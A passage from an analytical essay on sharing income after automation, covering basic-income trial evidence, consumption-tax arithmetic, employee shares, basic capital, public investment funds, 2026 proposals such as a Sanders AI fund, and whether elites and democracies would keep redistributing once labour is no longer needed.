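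Other studies of unearned money give a wide range of results.

- **American lotteries.** Using tax records, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, find that households earn about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. They pay 10 cents less in tax on those earnings, so they can spend another 60 cents. Richer households cut their earnings by more.
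- **Swedish lotteries.** Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) estimate a smaller reduction over the rest of a winner's life, from 17 cents per dollar for a 20-year-old to 4 cents for a 60-year-old.
- **Alaska.** The state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a public fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, find no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.
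- **Germany.** In a trial described by Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years. The share with a job didn't change, but recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less. Lower tax and social insurance payments cost the state roughly €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, though with so few people the true cost could be zero.

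The German and American trials conflict less than they seem to. The German trial can rule out only employment changes of more than five points in either direction, so a fall of 4.1 points would fit its data. The recipients also differed, as the Germans all lived alone and none was unemployed at the start.

Campaigners and sceptics both cite the many smaller American pilots. Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments and has funded some of the pilots, reviews more than 40 in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and concludes that cash strengthens employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count 122 pilots, 30 of which were randomised trials with published results on employment. Across those 30, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest it fell by an average of 3.2 points.

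The larger trials deserve more weight. Half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer, and on average researchers lost track of 37% of participants. Individual results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, which probably reflects chance more than real differences in the effect of cash. But size doesn't guarantee quality, since the largest trial, in Los Angeles, lost track of 55% of its participants.

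None of these studies closely resembles a world without jobs. People in a three-year trial know they'll need a job again when the money stops. The Alaskan dividend is permanent, but it was only about $1,600 in 2019. Jones and Marinescu think residents' extra spending supported local jobs and offset the income effect, but that can't happen if machines serve the extra customers. Almost everyone in these studies also lived among people who still went to work. Most of the money came from outside the group that received it, whereas a national payment needs taxes, which have effects of their own.

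The trials also found different effects on happiness. The Americans felt better in the first year, but the gain then disappeared. WU Vienna's *Long-term study finds stable labor supply and lasting gains in well-being* (2026) reports that the improvement in the German trial lasted. Most of the Germans kept their jobs, however, so the trial shows the effect of receiving money in addition to working, but not whether money can replace work.

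The size of the income effect matters much less after automation. The American lottery estimate implies that a payment of 40,000 would lead people to give up 20,000 of earnings, but they would earn only 5,000. If machines could replace them at roughly the same cost, output would fall by at most about 5% even if everyone quit. Before automation, a payment of just 10,000, funded by the owners, would have reduced output by as much. The loss after automation could be greater if a few of the remaining workers did something that no machine could.

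### Pay for the work that remains

Some people would still have to check what the machines are doing, and some patients would still want a human nurse. Korinek and Juelfs also expect "nostalgic" jobs, in which customers pay for a person because they prefer one.

A high basic income makes this work more expensive. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, as the earlier calculations assume, a person who lives on 20,000 and would work nights in a care home for another 4,000 will want 8,000 once she lives on 40,000. Korinek and Juelfs show that when people have more income from other sources, they offer less work and wages rise. Employers also have to offer better conditions. Conversely, cutting benefits lowers wages, which may help explain why some owners favour cuts.

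Higher wages of this kind aren't a waste, because they reflect how hard the work is on the people who do it. If nobody will clean sewers for less than 60,000 and a machine can do it for 50,000, the machine should do it.

There is little direct evidence that wages would rise. Bernhard and colleagues show that in theory a basic income could also lower pay, for example if people felt secure enough to accept worse terms for jobs they enjoy. They found no sign that employers had gained at recipients' expense, but 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million are too few to shift market wages.

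A consumption tax reduces what machine inspectors can buy with their pay, just as it reduces the reward for owners' oversight. At a rate of 100%, the state may have to offer inspectors twice as much as it would without the tax.

Learning may need a separate reward. People now study partly to earn more. If that reason disappears, too few may learn enough to oversee machines or judge a government's plans for them. Caring for relatives and serving on juries also benefit other people, so they pass Korinek and Juelfs's test for a subsidy. A basic income alone may not increase any of these activities. The American trial ruled out even small changes in the time recipients spent on childcare or self-improvement, and found no significant effect on degrees. In the German trial, about 3% more recipients enrolled in training or education.

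Paying for these activities directly costs less than attaching a work test to everyone's income. In the example economy, paying 100 students, carers and inspectors an extra 20,000 a year each would cost 2 million, or 2% of output. But people who are paid to attend a course will attend whether or not they learn anything.

### What 40,000 a head would cost

Paying each of the 1,000 people in the example economy 40,000 a year costs 40 million, or 40% of output. For comparison, Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income of 11% of GDP.

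Suppose the state funds the payment, which costs 40% of output, with a flat consumption tax. This leaves reinvested income untaxed until somebody spends it. The tax rate must equal the cost of the payment divided by what people consume before tax. If consumption is two-thirds of output, as in the United States today, the rate is 40 / 66.7, or 60%. If owners reinvest so much that consumption drops to 40% of output, the rate is 40 / 40, or 100%.

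Recipients also pay the tax when they spend their payments. With a 60% tax, 40,000 buys goods that cost 25,000 before tax, so 15 million of the 40 million returns to the state. The rates rise further if the state also needs money for hospitals, courts and roads. The last two rows of the table add other spending equal to 25% of output, about what American governments now raise in taxes.

| | Consumption is two-thirds of output | Consumption is 40% of output |
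|---|---|---|
| Consumption before tax | 66.7 million | 40 million |
| Tax rate for the basic income alone | 60% | 100% |
| What 40,000 buys, before tax | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Tax rate with other public spending | 98% | 163% |
| What 40,000 then buys, before tax | about 20,000 | about 15,000 |

Each of the 990 also has about 14,600 from wages and machines. With the 60% tax and no other public spending, they could each buy about 34,000 of goods a year, down from 64,000 before automation. Output would have to grow to about 1.9 times its level for them to catch up, compared with 4.4 times without redistribution.

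If consumption is only 40 million, no tax rate would let every person buy 40,000 of goods with the payment alone, because that would use up everything the economy produces for people to consume and leave nothing extra for the owners. People could get more only if the economy invested less or grew.

The state must also decide who should receive a universal payment. Korinek and Juelfs note that a payment tied to residence gives people a reason to move to the country. Before automation, a newcomer who found a job added 60,000 to output. Afterwards she adds 5,000 and receives a payment of 40,000, so a country that once wanted more workers may keep people out. Korinek and Juelfs argue that a truly universal payment would cover the whole world, and calculate that even $100 a year for each person would cost $790 billion, about what the world's ten most profitable companies earned in 2021.

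The payment also has to grow with the economy. In the untaxed AK economy, which grows 15.2% a year, a payment fixed at 40,000 would shrink from 40% of output to about 2.4% in 20 years. Growiec and colleagues consider linking the payment to output or to the capital stock, while Korinek and Juelfs prefer to link it to income that doesn't come from work. A payment set at 42% of machine income would have been about 17,000 a head before automation and 40,000 after. A government could start with a much smaller percentage now, and the payment would rise automatically if machines took over more of the work.

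## Giving people a share in the machines

A basic income shares out the income from machines but leaves the same few people owning them. The state could instead spread ownership, so that everyone receives part of that income from the start. The British economist James Meade argued for this in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964).

### What Meade feared from automation

Wages signal to employers how scarce labour is, and they also determine how much workers have to live on. Meade had seen these two roles conflict in Mauritius, where the population was growing fast and rich estate owners held most of the best land. Low wages would have created jobs, for instance by making it cheaper to weed the sugar cane by hand than to spray it. They would also have left nearly all the island's income with a few "sugar barons".

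James Meade thought automation could turn Britain into a richer version of Mauritius. Output per head would be very high, but an extra worker would add little output, so wages would have to be low for everyone to have a job. Many people would end up as butlers and kitchen maids to a few multi-millionaires. In 1960, the wealthiest 5% of people in Britain already owned 75% of personal wealth.

Meade rejected high minimum wages as the main remedy because they would destroy jobs. He thought taxing the rich to support the poor would do less harm, but the rates would have to be very high, and people without property would still depend on an employer or a public office for their income. He wanted to keep the welfare state and add wider private ownership and more state ownership.

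His account of how fortunes grow helps explain why ownership is unlikely to spread by itself. A person's property grows each year by

k = S(E + VK) / K,

where K is the property, V is the return on it, E is the person's wage and S is the part of income saved. Suppose a small owner has 50,000 of machines and a large owner has 45 million. Both earn a 20% return and save a tenth of their income.

- With a wage of 60,000 each, the small holding grows by 14% a year and the large one by 2%.
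- With a wage of 5,000 each, the small holding grows by 3% and the large one still grows by 2%.
- With no wages, both grow by 2%, so the small owner never catches up.

The gap widens if the large owner also saves more or earns a higher return. After automation, people with little property would therefore need someone to give them capital.

There are four main ways to do this, and they put different people in charge.

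| | Who chooses investments | Who monitors managers | What happens if people want to sell or spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee shares | The firm's managers, sometimes with workers voting | Employees and other shareholders | Many sell quickly |
| Basic capital accounts | Usually professional fund managers | Fund managers and other shareholders | Ownership concentrates again unless the law limits sales |
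| Public investment fund | The fund's managers, under rules that politicians set | The fund, which politicians and voters monitor in turn | Individuals can't sell, but a government can spend the fund |
| Direct state ownership | Officials, or managers they appoint | Ministers, auditors and voters | Individuals can't sell, but a government can sell the firms or spend their profits |

### Shares for employees

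Richard Freeman, an economist at Harvard, asks readers of *Who owns the robots rules the world* to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn their pay. A worker who owns the robot keeps the income and gains free time. If somebody else owns it, the worker has to look for a new job at lower pay.

Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, recommends expanding employee ownership, which already takes many forms. A trust owns all of the British retailer John Lewis on behalf of its staff, and each worker in Spain's Mondragon cooperatives has a vote. In the United States, 15.5 million people worked in 2015 for firms with employee share plans and owned about a fifth of those firms' value.

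Employees who own shares have a reason to work harder and to notice when colleagues don't. A British study found that share schemes raised value added per worker by about 2.5%. In American surveys between 2002 and 2014, 2.3% of workers with shares in their firm reported a layoff, compared with 9.9% of workers in firms without employee ownership. But the firms that chose these schemes were probably those best suited to them, so Freeman expects smaller gains if governments persuade other firms to adopt them.

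The amounts are also too small to replace wages. Among American workers who owned shares in their firm in 2014, the median holding was $10,000, or 23% of salary. A 5% return on that adds about 1% to pay. Freeman estimates that spreading share ownership and profit-sharing more widely might raise median income by around 5%, so he wants people to own capital outside their own firm too.

Holding more shares in their own firm would be risky for workers, because they could lose their jobs and their savings at the same time. Freeman cites one estimate that the sensible limit for such shares is 10–15% of a person's assets. Many workers avoid the risk by selling their shares as soon as they can, but then they no longer own part of the firm.

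The main weakness of employee ownership in a post-labour economy is that few people are employees. Suppose a bakery owned by its 100 workers replaces 95 of them with machines. If people have to sell their shares when they leave, the remaining five end up owning the bakery and its machines. Letting people keep their shares would protect them better, but it would do nothing for anyone who had never had a job. Freeman wants governments to act while firms still need workers to help bring in AI. That seems right, since workers can hardly bargain for shares once firms no longer need them.

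### Basic capital

*Basic capital* is an equal holding of income-earning assets for everyone, whether or not they work. In the automated example economy, machines earn 95 million a year. If the return is 20%, they are worth 475 million. Dividing 40% of the machines equally among the 1,000 people would give each person a holding worth 190,000.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, ask why the state should give people capital when it could give them cash and let them buy shares. One reason is that people who are used to living on wages may save too little. But they could also sell the capital they are given. If they sold a tenth of their remaining shares every year, about 65% would be gone after ten years. Trammell and Patel warn that in a world without wages, someone who spends her capital could hardly ever recover, and neither could her heirs. They suggest the state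 might have to limit how much people can spend each year.

Growiec and colleagues go further and say that people should not be able to transfer these holdings or accumulate more of them. This would prevent ownership from concentrating again, but somebody who needed an expensive operation couldn't use their 190,000 to pay for it. Shareholders who can't sell also lose one way of punishing bad managers. The ban would have to cover loans as well, because people could otherwise borrow against their future dividends and spend the money now.

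Equal holdings give people little reason to monitor managers. Suppose one of the 1,000 people discovers that a manager is wasting a million a year. She owns 0.04% of the machines, so stopping the waste would bring her only 400 a year. In a real country, with far more people, she would gain almost nothing. Meade expected people to pool their holdings in investment trusts and leave the choices to specialists.

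The history of American pension funds suggests that basic capital could spread income widely while leaving most investment decisions to a few fund managers. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1976 that workers would own at least half of company shares through their pensions by 1985. Freeman reports that the pension funds' share levelled off only slightly above the 35% Drucker had estimated for the early 1970s, and that a few Wall Street firms came to control the private pension business.

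### Why large owners have an advantage

Some concentration of wealth is useful because large investors can more easily afford to research companies. Suppose it costs 100,000 to investigate a new robotics company properly. That is 0.1% of a 100 million portfolio, but more than half of a 190,000 one. Trammell and Patel expect such advantages to grow because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge. They report that private firms, which small savers can rarely invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

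If small owners could easily hand their capital to a few large investors in return for a fair share of the profits, they would all be better off. Spreading the capital out again would therefore waste some of it. Trammell and Patel conclude that a country interested only in efficiency might as well let the state own everything and share the income equally. They see spreading power as the main reason to keep private ownership. Whether small shareholdings would protect anyone politically is a separate question.

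This tension is less severe if many small owners share the same managers. Several large funds could compete to manage people's basic capital. Each would be big enough to investigate companies, and people could leave a badly run fund. Growiec and colleagues mention that in 1994 the economist John Roemer described an economy with coupons and mutual funds. Sweden has a limited version, in which workers put 2.5% of their pay into private investment funds as part of their pension. Trammell and Patel also suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely and making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public.

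But the funds would still hold the votes. If the funds all bought the same companies on the advice of the same AI systems, people would have little real choice between them.

### A public fund with 40% of the machines

A public investment fund keeps the capital together and pays everyone a dividend. Suppose such a fund owns 40% of the machines in the automated example economy, worth 190 million. It earns 40% of the machines' yearly income of 95 million, or 38 million, which is 38% of output.

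The fund can't pay all of this out if it wants to keep its share. When the total stock of machines grows at a rate of g, the fund's holding has to grow at g too. With a return of r, it must reinvest g/r of its income, so

payout = income × (1 − g/r).

With a return of 20% and growth of 10%, the fund reinvests half the return and pays out 19 million, or 19,000 per person. The table shows how the payout depends on growth.

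| Growth of the machine stock | Part of income reinvested | Payment per person if the fund owns 40% | Payment per person if it owns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 28,500 | 71,300 |
| 10% | 50% | 19,000 | 47,500 |
| 15.2% | 76% | 9,100 | 22,800 |

At 10% growth, each of the 990 would have 19,000 from the fund and 5,000 from wages. If the fund had taken its shares from everyone in proportion, they would also have about 5,800 from their own machines. Their total would be around 30,000, less than half of the 64,000 they had before automation. To pay everyone 40,000, the fund would have to own 84% of the machines.

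The smaller payment would grow with the economy but take eight years to overtake 38,000, which is longer than most politicians can expect to stay in office, so a government could easily be tempted to pay out the whole 38,000. If it did, and other owners kept the total stock growing at 10%, the fund's share would fall from 40% to about 6% in 20 years.

The fund also has to get the machines, and buying them with borrowed money doesn't help if the state pays as much interest as the machines earn. Meade distinguished the property a state manages from what it owns after subtracting its debts. British public bodies managed 42% of the country's property in the early 1960s, but owed so much that their net ownership was −14%. If the state could borrow at 8% and earn 20%, it would make a profit in normal years, but taxpayers would bear the losses in bad ones.

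A one-off levy would build up public ownership faster than an annual wealth tax, but owners may fear that the state will impose another. Meade thought they would believe a promise not to repeat the levy only if the first one was so large that the state needed no more, and a levy that large would be very hard to carry out. He preferred to build up public ownership gradually through an annual wealth tax.

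His argument matters in an AK economy because growth there depends on saving. A tax may lead owners to save less, but total saving doesn't have to fall if the state invests the revenue. In the earlier example, a 50% capital income tax cut first-year investment from 76 million to 28 million because people spent the 50 million it raised. If a public fund had invested that money instead, first-year investment would have been 78 million.

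The drawback is that people have to wait for the fund to grow. Suppose the state adds about 5% of output to the fund every year, and the fund reinvests everything it earns. With a 20% return and 10% growth, the fund would own 40% of the machines after about 19 years. A government that expects wages to disappear should therefore start the fund while most people can still live on their wages.

Trammell and Ho point out that a shareholder, such as the fund, receives dividends wherever the company moves, whereas a tax on machines in one country loses revenue when the machines leave. Companies might still move before they had to hand over the shares. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal that would base each firm's contribution on its sales in the country, much as California does with its corporate tax.

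### Whether officials make good owners

Public ownership deals with one part of the owner's incentive problem, because a state that owns the machines doesn't need to persuade a few rich owners to wait for a return. It can decide how much to invest, and Meade noted that it can save out of its own profits without raising taxes.

Somebody still has to choose good projects and stop bad ones. An official has less reason than a private owner to close a failing factory, because the money being lost is not his own and closing it may bring bad publicity. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have a reason never to let them fail. It might also regulate them less strictly, since strict rules would reduce its own income.

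Experience with state firms supports part of this worry. In a 2001 survey of research on privatisation, the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter concluded that private firms were more efficient and more profitable than comparable state firms. But governments often used state firms to preserve jobs or keep prices low, which reduces profit even when managers do what the government wants. Preserving jobs would matter less after automation. Trammell and Patel add that state ownership doesn't require central planning, because AI managers could run competing state-owned firms. Officials would still have to set those managers' goals and let the firms that lose out close.

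Norway has avoided many of these problems by acting as an investor. Its fund, built from oil revenue, was worth $1.03 trillion in 2017, or $193,000 per person. It mainly supports government spending. The fund buys small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so other shareholders do much of the monitoring and Norwegian politicians have little to gain by interfering in any one firm.

A fund that owned 40% of all the machines in its own country couldn't work that way. It would be the largest shareholder in almost every company, so it would have to monitor company managers itself. It would also profit if rival companies stopped competing and raised their prices. One solution would be to divide the capital among several separately managed public funds, though this would lose some economies of scale.

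Alaska's fund shows that good investments don't guarantee residents' dividends. The state's yearly dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008, and was around $2,000 in the years before 2016. That year, the governor vetoed half of the money the legislature had approved for dividends, to reduce a large budget deficit. The fund still owned its shares, but residents had no personal claim on the earnings. Basic capital would make such a cut harder, because the government would have to take dividends from people's own accounts.

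Other public funds have lasted a long time. Texas created one for its schools in 1854, and in 2017 it held $41.4 billion and spent $1.06 billion on schools. Spending only about 2.6% a year leaves plenty to reinvest. But Texas, Alaska and Norway all built their funds on land or oil, so they didn't have to take shares from private investors. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how investors would respond to a levy on machines.

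State ownership therefore leaves much of the incentive problem to officials. How well they handle it depends on whether rules limit payouts, managers can lose their jobs, and firms compete. Meade also saw a reason to keep some property private, since people with their own capital are more secure and independent. He thought a mixture of state and private ownership was best, but admitted that he couldn't say how much of each there should be.

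### What the September 2026 survey recommends

In a survey published in September 2026, Growiec and colleagues compared the main proposals for sharing income after automation. They favour either basic capital or a basic income that is funded by a capital tax and rises with capital income.

In a single year, the two policies can produce the same incomes. Suppose all income comes from machines, and a person owns x times the average amount. If the state taxes 40% of that income and shares the revenue equally, her income becomes

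0.6x + 0.4

times the average. If the state instead takes 40% of everyone's machines and divides them equally, the formula is the same. In the example economy, each main owner owns 90 times the average amount of machines, so the owner's income falls from 90 to about 54 times the average. Each of the other 990 goes from about 0.1 times the average to 0.46.

The survey favours basic capital for other reasons. Basic capital changes who owns the machines as well as who receives the income, and the payments grow with the capital stock without a rule to raise them. If a tax funds a basic income instead, the owners keep the machines and have a reason to hide them, move them abroad or lobby for a smaller basic income. Growiec and colleagues call this last comparison, of the owners' incentives, speculative.

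They also discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to sell permits for building robots and computing hardware and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Firms would pay before building anything, which would make evasion harder. A tax on AI software or tokens comes last in their ranking because they expect income to shift from software to hardware.

Like the result on a 100% capital tax, the ranking doesn't cover how much income there would be. The framework also leaves out market power, gives no figures for the right size of a fund or tax, and doesn't model how the state would acquire the shares or who would monitor the managers. If investors expected further levies, basic capital could reduce investment as much as a tax. The survey gives good reasons to consider spreading ownership, but it can't show that this would cost less than taxing the owners.

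### Funds and accounts by December 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest public fund. His bill, published in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in the fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan includes dividends and money for housing and other public needs.

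The fund would hold about $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical blog post. That is roughly $20,000 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, everyone would get about $800, half of what Alaska paid in 2019. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money. The bill is close to the levy that Meade worried about, because investors in the next AI company might expect another levy.

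Giving the public a share in AI companies is popular, at least in surveys. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. This may overstate how many people would vote for the idea after a campaign, since Californians rejected a one-off tax of only 5% on billionaires in November.

President Donald Trump's administration has taken stakes in individual companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. OpenAI has published proposals for dealing with AI's economic effects, as has Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that the two companies may want insurance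 against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. If so, a public stake could expose taxpayers to losses as well as gains.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth. He presents it as his own proposal, not as government policy.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more modest plan, in which firms that received major public research grants, computing power or contracts would give 1–5% of their shares to a public fund. This should discourage investment less than a levy, because firms would get something in return and could refuse the deal, but it would also raise much less. If the fund owned 5% of every machine in the example economy and reinvested half its income, it could pay each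 person about 2,400 a year.

The United States already has investment accounts for children. Under an act that Congress passed in July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track share indexes, and children generally can't withdraw it before they turn 18. At 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by then. At the same return, an account would need to hold $200,000 to produce an income of $10,000 a year.

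## Whether owners and governments would keep sharing

A basic income or a public fund supports people only while somebody with power keeps it going. Governments have had practical reasons to share, because they needed people's work, taxes and military service. Several writers expect those reasons to disappear as machines take over jobs, and doubt that sharing would continue without them.

### Why elites gave up power

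Britain extended the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and existing voters could expect to pay for the change. Taxes rose from 8.1% of national product in 1867 to 18.8% in 1927. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite feared a revolution and that promises of money alone couldn't have prevented one.

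The reasoning is easiest to follow in the AK version of the example economy, where machines produce 100 million a year and there are no wages. Suppose only the ten main owners can vote. If we ignore growth, each of the other 990 people compares three yearly incomes.

- If the owners share nothing, each of the 990 gets about 10,000 from their own few machines.
- If a revolution destroys half the machines and the 990 divide up the rest, each gets about 50,500.
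- If the 990 can vote, and choose a permanent 50% tax that the state pays out equally, each gets about 55,000.

The owners would rather keep power and pay the 50% only in years when a revolution is possible. If a revolution is possible every second year, the 990 average about 32,500 and do better by revolting. Payments alone would prevent a revolution only if people could threaten one in about nine years out of ten. The owners can't convincingly promise to pay in years without that threat, because nobody could make them. Extending the vote solves this problem, since the 990 would set the tax every year. The owners would lose half their income, which is better for them than losing everything in a revolution.

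A constant threat of revolution makes extending the vote less necessary. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without first extending voting rights. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they have since corrected their paper's main formal result, so the exact threshold is less reliable than the general argument.

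The argument has some historical support. After revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But Democratic Audit notes that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Elites may have extended the vote because their values changed, because rival factions wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all these factors probably played a part, especially in votes for women. A change in values doesn't depend on anybody's job, so automation wouldn't necessarily reverse it.

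### What automation would change

In the calculation above, which leaves out work, the owners share because the 990 could seize the machines. Machines are easier to seize than skills, so automation could make a revolution more rewarding. But automation would weaken the owners' reasons to share if it made revolutions harder to win, or if owners had been sharing partly because they needed healthy and educated workers.

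Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, expects automation to give elites less reason to accept democracy. Industrial employers gained from public schools that trained their workers, and they lost money when those workers went on strike. States needed ordinary people to serve in mass armies. If machines can do the work, fight the wars and break up protests, elites have less to fear from refusing people a say. They also have more to lose from democracy, because a large class living on benefits might vote to take nearly everything. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only the last 200 or so, and Garfinkel thinks a return to dictatorship as the usual form of government is more likely than not.

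In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho explores a worst case but presents it as unlikely. A feudal lord was far richer than the peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he also needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith. An owner with enough robots would need none of these workers, and so would gain nothing by paying for schools, pensions or a basic income. Protest could also become harder. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems helped suppress it.

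Carvalho also describes a way for owners to escape taxes without leaving the country. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays tax on the profit and spends the rest on food, cleaning and clothes. If the family converted the factory to make household robots, the robots could clean the house and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would no longer buy or sell anything, so the state would have no transactions to tax.

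Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes a similar escape, which sets the highest tax that voters can impose:

highest tax rate = (A − B)/A.

Here A is what a machine produces for the market, and B is what it produces for its owner at home, untaxed. If A is 100 and B is 50, owners take their machines home once the tax on market output goes above 50%. If better robots raise B to 90, that limit falls to 10%, and winning the vote would give each of the 990 only about 19,000 a year, less than they would gain from a revolution. A tax on the machines themselves would avoid this limit, but inspectors would have to find and value machines inside private estates.

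### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on income that needs few workers. Saudi Arabia, for example, gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Researchers use the term *resource curse* for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be governed badly. A government that collects its money from oil wells doesn't need productive taxpayers, so it gains less from educating people or keeping them healthy. In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect advanced AI to have a similar effect when governments can live on taxes from a few AI companies. In 2022, taxes on company profits made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country.

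The evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of hundreds of studies, concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power, increases some kinds of corruption and makes violent conflict more likely in poorer countries. But oil could help dictators stay in power without turning democracies into dictatorships. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* finds that in countries with an established oil industry, even large swings in oil revenue have little effect on how democratic they are. *Crude Democracy* argues that oil can support either democracy or authoritarian rule, through different mechanisms.

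Public spending varies just as much. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s. Each then spent decades under a single autocrat and later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman's ruler expanded public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 per 1,000 births to 109.

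Neither ruler needed taxpayers, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a believable threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler and most of the Gulf monarchies did. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that such rulers can return to repression when the threat passes, and that AI would help them spot and stop a revolt early.

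Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and shares the benefits widely. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable and fairly honest officials, long before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies. However, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected to its contrast between Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, because the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. Any comparison between a few countries has the same problem.

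Oil is also an imperfect guide to machines because governments usually control the oil and can spend the money without asking anyone. Private owners hold most of the machines, so a government would have to tax them and might come to depend on them. Carvalho expects governments to strike deals in which AI companies accept higher taxes and gain influence over how the money is spent. Oil money can also make the rich less afraid of democracy, since it pays for public services that they would otherwise have to fund, but income from machines can't do this if the rich own the machines.

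In other ways, automation could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, and has a reason to educate people before the oil runs out. AI could replace the soldiers and clerks, and it won't run out. The oil states are good evidence that a government can neglect people it doesn't need, but weaker evidence that an established democracy would start to neglect them.

### Whether democracy can outlast its causes

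The online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that people without useful labour would depend on the owners' kindness. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that states can collect taxes by force instead of relying on kindness, and that citizens would still control the state through their votes. He doubts that American democracy survives mainly because workers get 60% of income instead of nothing. Owners also depend on the state, because most of what they have is legal title, which is worth something only because courts and police enforce it. If machines reliably followed official orders, they might strengthen an elected government at least as much as they strengthened the owners.

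Official orders today pass through many people, so anyone planning a coup has to recruit soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. Someone who controlled an army of robots would not need to recruit them. Christiano accepts that written rules and formal checks would have to replace the protection these people now provide. Whether democracy survives could then depend on details such as how many separate offices have to approve an order before the robots carry it out.

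Rich countries already support many people whose work earns little, including disabled and elderly people. Trammell and Ho see no reason in principle why this couldn't continue indefinitely. Each rich person pays tax because the others fund courts that punish anyone who doesn't, and the arrangement lasts as long as everyone expects it to. But pensions are a weak precedent, because old people vote in large numbers and nearly every worker expects to need a pension one day. Support for people who have never been able to work is a better precedent, but it too comes from societies where most adults have jobs.

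Extreme inequality could weaken democracy. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, compared many countries and found that economic inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where elected governments undermine democratic rules. They think it unlikely that the erosion caused the inequality. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* adds that a democracy's age is not the key predictor, so long-established institutions may not be enough protection. An earlier study, *Inequality and Democracy* (2009), found that inequality makes a democracy more likely to become a dictatorship but has no net effect on whether a dictatorship becomes democratic.

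Other researchers are less sure that inequality harms democracy. The review *Does inequality undermine democracy?* calls the evidence thin or at least mixed, and describes a 2015 study that found very little effect when it dealt more carefully with cause and effect. Schechtl (2025) also considers the research inconclusive, partly because most of it measures income rather than wealth. None of these studies could include a society as unequal as the automated example economy would be without redistribution. If inequality does harm democracy, sharing early would help preserve the votes that keep it going.

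### When sharing costs almost nothing

Owners might keep sharing because it would cost them so little. Caplan relied on this when he trusted charity to look after people without assets. In Bet On It, he suggested abolishing the welfare state as obsolete.

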